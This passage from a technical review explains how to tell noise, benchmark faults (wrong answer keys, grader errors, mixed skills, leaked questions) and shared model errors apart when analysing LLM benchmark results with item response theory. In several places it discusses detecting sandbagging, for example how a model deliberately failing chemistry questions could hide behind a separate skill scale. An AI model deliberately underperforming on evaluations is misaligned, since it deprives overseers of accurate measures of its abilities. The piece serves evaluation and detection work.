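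Luo and colleagues prefer another explanation, which they call format brittleness: some models respond to how familiar a question looks rather than how difficult it is. Their main evidence is that weak models with three or more correct answers on very hard questions mostly fell below the cutoff. But l_z falls by construction when a weak model answers a hard question correctly, so the link does not explain why the model got it right. Random guessing on a dozen four-option questions would also give three correct answers on average.

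The paper is inconsistent about the cause of these errors. It calls the cause for any individual model "an open question" when presenting the response profiles, but its advice to practitioners states that surface format drives the errors. The evidence supports only the more cautious statement. Every model saw the questions in a single format, so the study could not show whether changing the format would change which questions a model missed. A direct test would reorder the options or reword the questions and check whether the odd passes and failures shifted to different questions.

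Format may also have mattered, because the models had to answer with a single letter. Luo and colleagues treated answers their software couldn't read as failures to follow the instructions. CodeLlama's overall accuracy of 14.8% is low enough to suggest this happened often.

Whatever the cause, a single cutoff for all models would flag weak ones more often, and it may not carry over from one test to another. It would be fairer to compare each model with others of similar ability on the same test.

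### Missing the easier half of a pair

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary misfit another way in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, using pairs of questions whose order of difficulty is beyond dispute. Their benchmark, ConsisEval, has 732 pairs in mathematics, coding and following instructions. One easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The harder question adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows. Solving the harder question requires every step of the easier one, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate difficulty.

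They measured the chance that a model answers the easy question correctly, given that it has answered the harder one correctly:

consistency score = Σ P(aᵢ)P(bᵢ) / Σ P(bᵢ)

Here P(aᵢ) and P(bᵢ) are the model's chances of correctly answering the easy and hard questions in pair i. The score is the model's average accuracy on the easy questions, with more weight on pairs whose hard question it can usually solve. If success on the easy and hard questions were unrelated across pairs, the score would equal plain accuracy on the easy questions.

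GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score, averaging 92.2% over the three subjects. Its average failure rate was 11.4% on all the easy questions and 7.8% on those whose harder partner it had solved. In mathematics the two rates were close, at 3.8% and 3.2%, because it solved 92.8% of the harder questions and the second rate therefore excluded few cases. Still, GPT-4 Turbo seems to have failed roughly 3% of the mathematics questions that were well within its ability, which is the kind of failure that the ceiling in the four-parameter formula allows for.

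A high consistency score partly reflects high ability. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured where each score fell between the model's accuracy on the easy questions and an estimated maximum for a model of equal ability. On coding, GPT-4 Turbo scored 88.1% but was 35% of the way to its maximum, while Llama2-70B-Chat scored 74.7% and was 82% of the way. The weaker model failed more easy questions, but its failures were closer to the pattern expected from question difficulty.

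Yang and colleagues read some of GPT-4's failures on easy mathematics questions. In one, the model used Thursday's figure when it needed Tuesday's, and in another it started counting from day 1 instead of day 0. It also kept calculating after reaching the right answer, misread a question and made an arithmetic mistake. Most of these look like slips, and Yang and colleagues could not find a deeper cause.

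Later models also fail isolated questions, sometimes too consistently for the failures to be random slips. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) gave three chatbots 21 physics questions about relative motion, 30 times each. All three answered 11 of the questions correctly nearly every time. On a question about combining velocities, GPT-5.2 failed all 30 times, mostly choosing the same wrong option, while Gemini 3 Flash was almost always right. A model that slips 3% of the time would essentially never fail 30 times in a row, so this failure is systematic.

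### Words that people find and models miss

Once an analyst knows that a failure is systematic, the next step is to find what the missed questions have in common. Tuck and Verma (2025) did this in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, using 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles. In each puzzle, the player forms words of at least four letters from a set of seven. Every word must include one particular letter, and letters can repeat. Tuck and Verma had results from 10,000 people per puzzle and tested 39 configurations of Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, varying model size and how much reasoning the model could do.

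Words that were harder for people were also somewhat harder for the models, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.42. But the models nearly always missed ten words that more than 80% of people found. The table gives six of them, with the models' average success on words of the same length for comparison.

| Word | People who found it | Models' success | Models' success on words of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
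| data | 91% | 6% | 28% |
| toon | 92% | 8% | 28% |
| papa | 89% | 4% | 28% |
| momma | 88% | 3% | 21% |
| illicit | 84% | 2% | 9% |
| annotation | 86% | 3% | 3% |

The last column makes the failures look less dramatic. The models found few words of any kind, partly because 30 of the 39 configurations were Qwen3 models, and even the best of those found only 23% of the answers. They missed "annotation" about as often as other words of ten or more letters. The short words are the anomalies. At the usual rate for four-letter words, the models would have found "data" about 54 times in 195 attempts, but they found it 12 times.

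Tuck and Verma noticed that the ten words fell into a few groups. Five have doubled consonants, such as "illicit" and "ammo", and three have other repeated letters, such as "papa". "Acai" is a loanword, and they class "data" as having an unusual letter pattern for such a common word. They suggest that the models rely too heavily on how plausible a string of letters looks, and so miss valid words with unusual spellings. The word "data" is surely in the models' vocabulary, and the models never used a letter outside the permitted set, so the problem seems to be retrieving the word under the puzzle's constraints.

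This would be an innocent systematic cause, but Tuck and Verma call it an untested hypothesis. They also named the groups after seeing the misses. Repeated letters are probably common in Spelling Bee answers, because players have only seven letters. A stronger test would compare all answers that have repeated letters to other answers of the same length and human difficulty.

Among the Qwen3 models, the number of tokens a word was split into had no effect after controlling for the word's length. Tokenization is therefore an unlikely cause of the general decline with length, but this result doesn't show whether it affected these ten words.

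Tuck and Verma ran the Qwen3 models with a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse pieces of text that have already appeared. This may also have contributed, since it could have counted against words like "papa". It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Claude and GPT configurations missed "papa" in at least 22 of their 27 attempts, and the study lists no such penalty for them.

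Finding this pattern required human data. Nearly all of these 39 configurations shared the failure, so difficulty estimates based on them would have hidden it.

### Changing the question to test the cause

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tested their explanation by experiment. They took 97 well-known puzzles and changed them slightly to make the answers obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving this takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

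All ten models did worse on the trivial versions, with drops ranging from 13 points for OpenAI's o3 to 62 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Malek and colleagues suspected that the models were recalling the famous puzzles, so they changed the setting and wording of 64 trivial versions but kept the logic. For example, they turned the chameleons into football fans. The table gives four models' accuracy on those 64.

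| Model | Famous puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

All nine models tested on the reworded versions did better on them. Some of the gains amount to only a few questions, and the new wording may have been clearer, but the models' written solutions also suggest that they were recalling the original puzzles. Of o1's 97 solutions to the trivial puzzles, 38 contained material from the original puzzle. In 22 of those, o1 gave almost exactly the original solution, which was wrong for the trivial puzzle.

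In the same study, Malek and colleagues also found failures that look more like noise. They gave the models long but simple tasks, such as counting several words in a paragraph, and accuracy usually fell as the tasks grew. Small errors add up, so a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, even though no single step is difficult.

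More recent models still fail on some everyday questions. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, some recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions of this kind, in which numbers and other details distract from the fact that the plan can't work. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight models were below 30%. These figures don't show how often models fail on everyday questions, because Wu and colleagues kept only questions that a strong model had already got wrong. Models with better general reasoning also tended to avoid the trap more often, so many of these questions would probably count as merely hard in an item response model.

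When Wu and colleagues asked about the obstacle without the distracting task, the models could usually identify it. Sometimes they noticed it in the original question but went along with the plan anyway, as GLM-5.1 did on 44% of the questions. The models had not been instructed to fail, but an evaluator who found that a model knew the relevant fact and still answered incorrectly might suspect sandbagging.

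## Departures caused by faulty or mixed benchmarks

The models in the previous section did give wrong answers, but other departures come from the benchmark. It may have wrong answer keys, use a grader that misreads answers, or measure two different skills on one scale. These faults are common enough that an analyst should rule them out before suspecting the model.

### Wrong answer keys

Suppose a question has two options and the answer key marks the wrong one as correct. Weak models guess, so about half of them match the key. Strong models choose the right answer, so they almost never match the key. The chance of a "correct" mark falls as ability rises, which breaks an assumption of IRT. If the analyst doesn't let any item's curve fall with ability, the closest fit is a flat line. With ten weak and ten strong calibration models, about five of the 20 match the key, so the flat line predicts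 about 25% success for every model.

One such item gives a strong model a residual of only −0.25. But if 50 questions on one topic have this fault, the fitted model predicts 12.5 successes and the strong model has none. This gap of about four standard deviations looks just like sandbagging on the topic.

Land and Bikel searched for this reversal directly. Holding the models' abilities fixed, they fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0, and compared the average log-likelihoods:

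Δℓ = ℓ(ceiling 0) − ℓ(ceiling 1)

The strongest models' answers match the key when the curve's ceiling is 1, but differ from it when the ceiling is 0, because the curve then falls from the guessing floor towards zero. A positive Δℓ means that a ceiling of 0 fits better.

This test gave positive values for 874 of about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, based on the answers of 114 models. Of the 200 items with the highest values, 95% had wrong labels, excluding items on which either answer was defensible. Of all 874, 81% were either mislabelled or subjective. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key, reached 91.5% on its own top 200, so an analyst can get most of the benefit without fitting anything.

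These precision figures rely on GPT-5.4, which judged each label after reading other models' arguments for and against it. Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious items by hand, but a language model judge may make the same mistakes as the models whose answers led to the flags. The method also misses many faulty items, since about 3% of the unflagged items, or roughly 500 to 600, were mislabelled or subjective.

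Many of the errors were inherited from older benchmarks. One question asks how far prey dropped by a hawk travels along its curved path before it lands. The original answer was 209.1 metres. When MMLU-Pro expanded the question to ten options, the answer key changed to 198.7 metres, and a later benchmark, JudgeBench, copied the mistake.

Benchmark errors also cluster, which can distort slice tests. The share of flagged items was below 1% on GSM8K but 32% in one part of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, which score other models' responses. That part pairs a very terse "good" response with a detailed "bad" one. For one programming request, the response labelled as better was a single sentence that restated the task without any code. A model that preferred working code would show a large excess of failures in that slice.

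A flag doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked. On these six, weak models seem to have guessed while strong ones chose the same tempting wrong option. A wrong answer key would produce the same pattern of results, so someone has to read the question to tell the two apart.

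The fit did not include the most extreme cases, 27 items on which every model except the reward models disagreed with the answer key. Land and Bikel examined each one and judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be subjective. So when every model fails an item, it is reasonable to suspect the key before the models, at least on benchmarks like these, where most labels record which of two responses is better.

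### Questions that disagree with the rest of the test

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used a different signal, the correlations between items. If a single ability drives success on every item, models that pass one item should be more likely to pass any other. Two items can therefore be positively correlated or uncorrelated, but negatively correlated only by chance. Truong and colleagues averaged each item's correlations with all the others and sent the 50 most suspicious items from each of nine benchmarks to reviewers, including doctors for the medical questions and a native speaker for the Thai ones.

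The reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 items (84%) on one of the nine benchmarks, and in a smaller share on the other eight. On GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 faulty questions that an earlier manual revision had missed. The earlier revision had identified 88 faulty questions out of 997, and correcting for them moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest in the ranking to second place.

On one of the faulty items, understanding the question better could lower a model's score. The item, from a safety benchmark, asked in heavy slang for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" (slang for a woman) who runs a technology company. It tested whether the model would write a negative stereotype of a woman. Models that didn't know the slang wrote about actual birds and passed.

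### Errors in the code behind the key

Some benchmarks compute their answer keys with software, so one bug can corrupt the answers to a whole category of questions. MedCalc-Bench gives a model a patient's notes and asks for a clinical score, such as a measure of kidney function. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) checked the code for the benchmark's 55 calculators and found more than 20 errors. In one, a misspelling of "liver disease" meant that patients with the condition never received the points for it.

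Krohn-Grimberghe then examined the most persistent failures. A mid-range model, GLM-4.6V, missed 198 of 1,100 questions even with the formula in the prompt. The stronger GPT-5.2-Thinking solved 140 of those, leaving 58. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 of these to the benchmark and 29 to likely model errors, and could not decide about the other 10. Ten of the 19 benchmark faults came from a single naming mismatch in one calculator, so an analyst who grouped failures by calculator would have found a striking cluster that did not reflect model ability.

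The split is one researcher's judgment, partly guided by GPT-5.2-Thinking's assessment of its own answers, and a model may too often attribute its errors to the answer key. But the bugs in the code support at least some of the 19. The other half of the persistent errors were probably the model's own.

### Two skills on one scale

A benchmark with a perfect answer key can still produce misfit if it mixes skills. Suppose a test has 50 maths questions and 50 history questions, with half of each at difficulty −1 and half at +1. A model has an ability of 1.5 in maths and −1.5 in history. It answers 50 of the 100 questions correctly, so its estimated overall ability is 0. The table compares its results with those the one-parameter formula predicts for that ability.

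| | Easy maths | Hard maths | Easy history | Hard history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected passes (of 25) | 18.3 | 6.7 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
| Actual passes | 23 | 16 | 9 | 2 |

The only unusual thing about the model is that it is better at maths than at history. It misses easy history questions and passes hard maths questions, so its l_z is −2.1, low enough to flag the model. It also has 14 excess failures in history. With a separate ability for each subject, its l_z is −0.1 in both.

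Safety benchmarks are a real example. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the ability of 134 models separately on each of eight safety benchmarks, then used factor analysis to find how many underlying traits could explain the results. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Depending on the statistical criterion, two or three factors were needed, but one was clearly too few.

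The three factors were strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and a third called contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.01, so how readily a model refuses harmful requests is almost unrelated to how truthful it is. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes by answering them. Ability on it had correlations of about −0.7 with ability on two benchmarks that reward refusal. If these benchmarks were combined into a single "safety" scale, a strict model would pass difficult refusal items but fail harmless requests that most models answer, so it would look erratic even though it was consistently strict. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided this problem in their sandbagging experiment by using one kind of request from one benchmark.

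A benchmark that seems to measure one skill can also depend on a second. When Krohn-Grimberghe added the formulas to the MedCalc-Bench prompts, GLM-4.6V's accuracy rose from 52% to 82%. Much of the benchmark's difficulty had come from remembering formulas, which is a separate skill from finding the right numbers in a patient's notes. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* lists dependence on something outside the intended skill, such as irrelevant knowledge or a quirk of format, among the common flaws in benchmark questions. A second skill can also make two sound questions negatively correlated. Truong and colleagues use negative correlation to flag faulty questions, so their method can flag sound ones too.

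The usual remedy is to fit a separate scale for each skill, as the MedIRT study did for each medical topic. Languages may need separate scales too, since Dhar and colleagues found only moderate agreement in question difficulty across languages.

But more scales don't always describe the models better. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using results from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. It used the AUC to measure how well each structure separated correct from incorrect answers that were hidden during fitting. A single general ability scored 0.90, and adding a specific ability for each benchmark raised this to 0.95. Letting those specific abilities correlate with one another improved the fit to the visible answers but lowered the score on hidden answers to 0.77. Prediction of hidden answers is therefore a better guide to the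 number of scales than fit alone.

Separate scales can also hide sandbagging, as ADeLe's ability profiles can, because a model that deliberately fails chemistry questions will get a low chemistry ability. The analyst should therefore also check whether other models have similar gaps between their abilities. A model that is strong in physics and biology but very weak in chemistry may need an explanation if no other model has that profile.

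### Questions that stand or fall together

Near-duplicates and questions about the same passage violate the assumption that answers are independent given ability. RM-Bench, for example, builds several versions of each item by changing the style of the responses. Four of the 27 items that every model failed were versions of one question about a fraction, so one bad question counted as four failures.

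The standard check is Yen's Q3, which is a correlation between residuals. For items j and k it is

Q3 = correlation across models of (xⱼ − Pⱼ) and (xₖ − Pₖ)

If ability explains everything the two items have in common, Q3 should be close to zero. A clearly positive value means that models which do unexpectedly badly on one item tend to do unexpectedly badly on the other. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), which applies the statistic to university grades, notes that a low Q3 doesn't guarantee independence. It sets a threshold relative to the average Q3 of all pairs, merges any pair above it into one item, and repeats until no pair exceeds the threshold.

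Q3, the correlation between two items' residuals, is unreliable when there are few test-takers. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) explains that with only 48 responses, errors in the estimated scale make Q3 positive even if the items are independent. To address this, the paper estimates ability without the two items being tested and compares the result with data simulated from the fitted model.

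*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports Q3 for five common benchmarks, calculated from the answers of roughly 3,500 to 4,700 models. In the table, "adjusted" means relative to the average.

| Benchmark | Average Q3 | Pairs with adjusted Q3 above 0.20 | Pairs above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.004 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
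| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.011 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| ARC (school science) | 0.011 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 0.007 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that independence holds reasonably well, apart from a small share of pairs that probably have a template or topic in common. Hardy and colleagues found remaining dependence under every structure they tried, and argue that it undermines the use of these scores as measurements. The two findings are compatible, because Li and colleagues had already removed items that correlated poorly with the total score, and because a small share of pairs can still be many pairs. If the TruthfulQA figure holds across all 627 of its remaining questions, a typical question is noticeably dependent on about 13 others.

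For ranking models on a whole benchmark, that may not matter much. It matters more in a slice, because an analyst who groups questions by topic or template is collecting exactly the ones most likely to be tied together. If the average correlation between residuals in a slice of n items is r, the variance of the total is larger than the independent case by a factor of roughly

1 + (n − 1)r

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each of 50 items and fails 20 instead of the expected 10. If the outcomes are independent, 20 failures is 3.5 standard deviations above the expected number. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.2, the excess is only 1.1 standard deviations. Even a correlation of 0.02 nearly doubles the variance and reduces the excess to 2.5 standard deviations.

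Residuals can be correlated because the questions depend on each other or because they share a second skill. The content of the questions usually shows which is more likely. Ten questions about one story provide little more evidence than one question, but ten otherwise unrelated history questions may reveal a real weakness in history.

### Scoring errors

The 1s and 0s in the results table are a grader's judgments of what the model did, and they may be wrong. Some graders are simple rules that compare text. Others are language models, which can judge longer answers but make mistakes of their own.

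For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues asked physicists to review questions from six physics benchmarks and sort the apparent failures into model errors, grader errors and faulty questions or keys. For three benchmarks drawn from public exercises, they reviewed only questions on which a grader had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol wrong. The grader or the benchmark was at fault in 148 of these 152 cases, and the model in only four, even though such consistent failures would normally suggest a systematic cause.

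Grading errors caused most of the trouble on two of the three benchmarks. In one case, the grader gave the model no credit for a rope's tension of P/(3√6), although this equals the answer key's √6P/18. On the third benchmark, UGPhysics, a language model helped with the grading, and 18 of the 22 apparent failures came from faulty questions or answer keys.

After the review, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on 116, so part of the rise comes from dropping questions. The reviewers read only failures on this benchmark too, so a flawed question that the model happened to pass could stay in, and the corrected score may be slightly too high.

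CritPt, a benchmark of research-style problems, is a better test of grading because Ansari and colleagues scored the model before changing any questions. The published score was 32.3% on 70 problems. The model scored 82.6% on the 56 problems the reviewers had the expertise to check, when its answers were graded against the reviewers' own solutions by a different grader. Those 56 may have been easier than the rest, but that could hardly explain the whole gap.

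Random grading mistakes act like a lower ceiling, producing scattered failures on easy items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that this instability depends heavily on the grader. When they collected answers from the same services again, the typical service's results differed from its earlier ones on 2.8% of items under a trained classifier, but on 25% under a grader that applies a threshold to similarity with reference answers. Some of that difference comes from changes in the models' answers, and the rate was far lower for the service whose results had drifted.

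We would see a disagreement rate of 25% if each recorded result had about a 15% chance of being flipped at random. A model with a 98% chance of really passing an item would then be marked as failing it 16% of the time. An analyst who expected it to fail only 2% of the time would find many surprising failures that were only grading noise.

Lenient graders have the opposite effect. They pass weak models on items those models should fail, which creates a floor in the pass rate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest this is why a formula with a floor fitted HarmBench better, by one of their criteria, than the two-parameter formula. HarmBench has no answer options to guess from, so guessing can't explain the floor.

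### Right answers in the wrong format

Format errors are more dangerous than random ones, because a model that always writes its answers in the same format will lose marks consistently. Truong and colleagues describe a GSM8K question about the cost of popsicles and ice cream for which the grader accepted 7 dollars but rejected 7.00. The grader also took the last number in a response as the answer, so a model that finished by restating part of the question could lose the mark.

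Grading issues were the main fault in that version of the benchmark. Reviewers found problems in about 30 of the first 100 questions, and 93.3% of those were grading issues, according to Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work. That is about 28 questions, compared with one ambiguous question and one wrong answer key. Checking only the questions and keys would have missed nearly all of the problems, because grading issues show up only when someone reads the models' answers.

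Arithmetic problems with prices are often easy. If a strict grader rejects answers written as 7.00, a model that writes prices this way would fail these easy items but pass harder ones whose answers are whole numbers. Its l_z would be low, and repeating the test would make the pattern look more systematic. Rescoring the same answers with a more flexible grader would remove the pattern.

### Leaked questions

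The faults so far mostly produce unexpected failures. When test questions leak into a model's training data, the direct result is unexpected success.

Leaks can also create false failures on the items that did not leak. A model with a true ability of 0 should pass about 50 of 100 items of difficulty 0. If it has memorised 40 of the answers, it passes those 40 and about half of the other 60, for a total of 70. Its estimated ability rises to 0.85, and at that level it should have passed 42 of the 60 unleaked items instead of 30. An analyst might conclude that the model was holding back on those 60 items, when they are the only ones that measure its real ability.

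Wrong answer keys can reveal leaks. A capable model should disagree with a wrong key, so frequent agreement suggests that the model learned the key. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels their method flagged, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from public sources, which may have overlapped with the benchmarks. The developers may also have tuned it, directly or indirectly, to do well on such tests. Land and Bikel could not inspect the training data, and they treat the result as a reason to investigate.

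New questions are the most direct protection against memorised answers. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) uses 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, so no model can have memorised the answers from a public source. But AI agents did almost as well without web search or the relevant papers, which suggests that they had memorised much of the physics literature. Such memory is arguably part of a physicist's ability, but it may make a problem easier for a model than we would expect of a new problem.

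### An order of checks

The order of these checks matters because each one depends on the marks, keys and scales that come before it. An analyst who starts with l_z and stops there has skipped all of them. A reasonable sequence is:

1. Read the model's full answers to the items it unexpectedly failed, and rescore them by hand or with a second grader. Count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.
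2. Check the keys and wording of those items, starting with any that the strongest models also failed. Review a random sample of the model's passes in the same way, because reading only the failures can only improve its score. Then drop or correct the faulty items and estimate the difficulties and abilities again.
3. Recalculate the misfit within each skill, using hidden answers to decide how many skills to separate. Compare any large gap between skills with the gaps in other models.
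4. Look for near-duplicates and high Q3 values among the remaining failures, and merge items that are really one question. For a slice, measure how much the excess varies among ordinary models instead of relying on the formula for independent items.
5. Look for leaks among the unexpected successes, and estimate the model's ability again from questions it is unlikely to have seen. Failures that were surprising at the inflated ability may be ordinary at the new one.

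## Errors that different models share

If a language model's failures are noise once we know its ability and the question's difficulty, they should not help us predict another model's failures. Suppose two models from different companies each have a 90% chance of passing a question. After we learn that the first one failed, the second one's chance should still be 90%. If the chance drops, the models have something in common that ability and difficulty don't account for, such as the same false claim in their training data.

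The natural test is to correlate two models' residuals across all the questions:

r = correlation across items of (x₁ − P₁) and (x₂ − P₂)

The correlation r compares two models across many questions, unlike Q3, which compares two questions across many models. If failures are noise, r should be close to zero. A positive r means that the two models tend to fail unexpectedly on the same questions. However, r depends heavily on how the analyst calculates P.

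### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both had missed. Excluding correct answers matters because any two accurate models agree on most questions. The data came from 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard that uses MMLU questions, and 349 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses the harder MMLU-Pro.

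Kim and colleagues used as their baseline a model that picks among the wrong options at random. Two such models would agree a third of the time on HELM, where each question has three wrong options, and 12.7% of the time on the other leaderboard, where most questions have nine. The real models agreed 60% and 42% of the time on average. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It also rose with accuracy, even after controlling for those factors. One HELM pair, from Google and a company called Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both missed, which seems unlikely to be coincidence, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

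For most pairs, though, the baseline is too low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If models that miss a question choose its three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, two independent models will agree 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) found uneven choices like these on 3,202 real questions with records of students' answers. Models that erred chose the wrong option most popular with students 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. The smallest model chose the students' first, second and third most popular wrong options 52%, 33% and 16% of the time. Two independent models with those rates would agree at least 40% of the time. Tempting options account for some of the agreement on HELM, but it isn't clear they account for all of it.

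There are also innocent reasons for agreement to rise with accuracy. When an answer key is wrong, two models that both choose the right answer count as making the same mistake, and accurate models do this most often. Strong models may also fall for different options than weak ones do. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, built on an item response model that gives each option its own curve:

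P(option k) = e^(aₖθ + cₖ) / Σ e^(aₘθ + cₘ)

Here cₖ is the option's basic attractiveness, aₖ is how its appeal changes with ability, and the sum runs over all the options. They fitted an extended version to 189 models and 31,554 questions. Ability estimates based only on the models' wrong answers had a rank correlation of 0.943 with estimates based on all their answers. So which wrong option a model picks depends strongly on its ability, and two strong models will often pick the same one even if nothing else connects them. A fairer version of the test would compare observed agreement with the agreement this formula predicts.

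### How unequal difficulty creates agreement

Differences in difficulty cause a similar problem for measures based on right and wrong answers. Suppose two models take a test with 100 easy and 100 hard questions. Each has a 90% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 30% chance of answering a hard one correctly, so each has an expected accuracy of 60%. Their answers are otherwise independent.

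| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Total | Total expected from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 81 | 9 | 90 | 72 |
| Only one passes | 18 | 42 | 60 | 96 |
| Both fail | 1 | 49 | 50 | 32 |

The two models each score 60%. They get the same result on 140 questions, compared with the 104 expected from their accuracy alone, and their results have a correlation of 0.375 across the whole test. The correlation is zero among the easy questions and among the hard ones, so the overall figure reflects the difference in difficulty and is not evidence that the models share a weakness.

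### Adding difficulty to the baseline

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) asked how much of the reported agreement comes from this effect. (Monoculture is the usual term for AI models behaving too much alike.) They compared four baselines, using 72 models on HELM's 14,042 questions and 451 models on 11,994 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard.

One was Kim and colleagues' random choice among wrong options. Another came from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. In its simplest form, it expects two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ to choose the same option on a question with K options with probability

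p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (K − 1)

Neither baseline allows for some questions being harder than others. The remaining two were versions of an item response model:

P = Φ(aθ + d)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic curve. A higher d means an easier item. The restricted version sets d to zero for every item, so only the full version accounts for difficulty.

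Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as an item, which turned HELM's 14,042 questions into 56,168 items. A model passes an item by choosing a right option or by not choosing a wrong one. A tempting wrong option counts as a hard item, so the full version also accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others, which Kim and colleagues' baseline leaves out.

Under the three baselines that did not include difficulty, most pairs of models had clearly positive correlations. Adding difficulty made the correlations much weaker, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Jo and colleagues show this in colour-coded grids of model pairs and give no average for the drop. The pattern was similar when they treated whole questions as items. Little correlation remained on HELM, but some remained on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

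It would be easy to read too much into the overall drop, because the fitting procedure nearly guarantees it. In the logistic version of this model, the best-fitting difficulty for an item makes the models' residuals on that item sum to zero. If the residuals are about equally variable, the average correlation over all pairs of m models must then be close to

−1 / (m − 1)

which is −0.014 for 72 models. This holds whether the models are independent or all share the same blind spots. Jo and colleagues used a normal curve and some penalties to stabilise the fit, so it is only approximately true of their results. But it means that the informative part of the grid is the pattern, meaning which models correlate more than others, and that the average says almost nothing.

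### Changing the set of models

The pattern also depends on which models the analyst includes, because a fault that all of them share is counted as question difficulty. Suppose the data contain only four closely related models, and a shared fault makes them all fail a question. Their residuals on that question are zero. If the analyst adds four unrelated models of the same ability that pass it, the related models' residuals drop to −0.5 and the unrelated models' residuals are +0.5, so the shared fault now shows up as a correlation.

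Jo and colleagues saw this on HELM. When they fitted the full item response model to OpenAI's models alone, the correlations between those models were little more than noise, even though the models probably share much of their design and training. Correlations between the OpenAI models appeared as the researchers added other companies' models and refitted.

Jo and colleagues repeated the experiment with models they had trained themselves to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty of these were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Although the researchers knew that the forests shared a method, the forests looked independent of one another when the baseline was fitted to them alone. Their correlations emerged as the researchers added two logistic regressions, 15 neural networks and finally 25 artificial models that succeeded at random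 regardless of the question.

Adding many artificial models that succeed at random could cause the opposite mistake. Each is equally likely to answer any question correctly, so together they make the estimated difficulties more alike. In the extreme, the analysis reduces to the accuracy-only baseline, which produces spurious agreement. A diverse set of models helps only if roughly the same questions are hard for all of them.

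A baseline can also be too flexible. Jo and colleagues prove that some set of hidden properties can explain away any pattern of agreement. Their proof gives each question a hidden property that lists which models will pass it. Once we know the list, every model's chance of success is either 0 or 1, and there is no correlation left to explain. In practice, when Jo and colleagues let each model have more separate abilities, up to 64, the remaining correlations shrank towards zero on both leaderboards.

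Analysts therefore can't use the data to choose the baseline. Jo and colleagues advise them to decide in advance what kinds of agreement they would consider unremarkable, try several defensible baselines, and investigate when the results differ. They did this themselves by fitting two abilities per model. On HELM, the two abilities collapsed into one that closely tracked accuracy. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the models formed two clusters, which seemed to match developer and model family but did not match accuracy or strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some monoculture on that leaderboard. For HELM, they could not tell whether the models are independent or just too similar for the method to work.

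### Errors in the same direction

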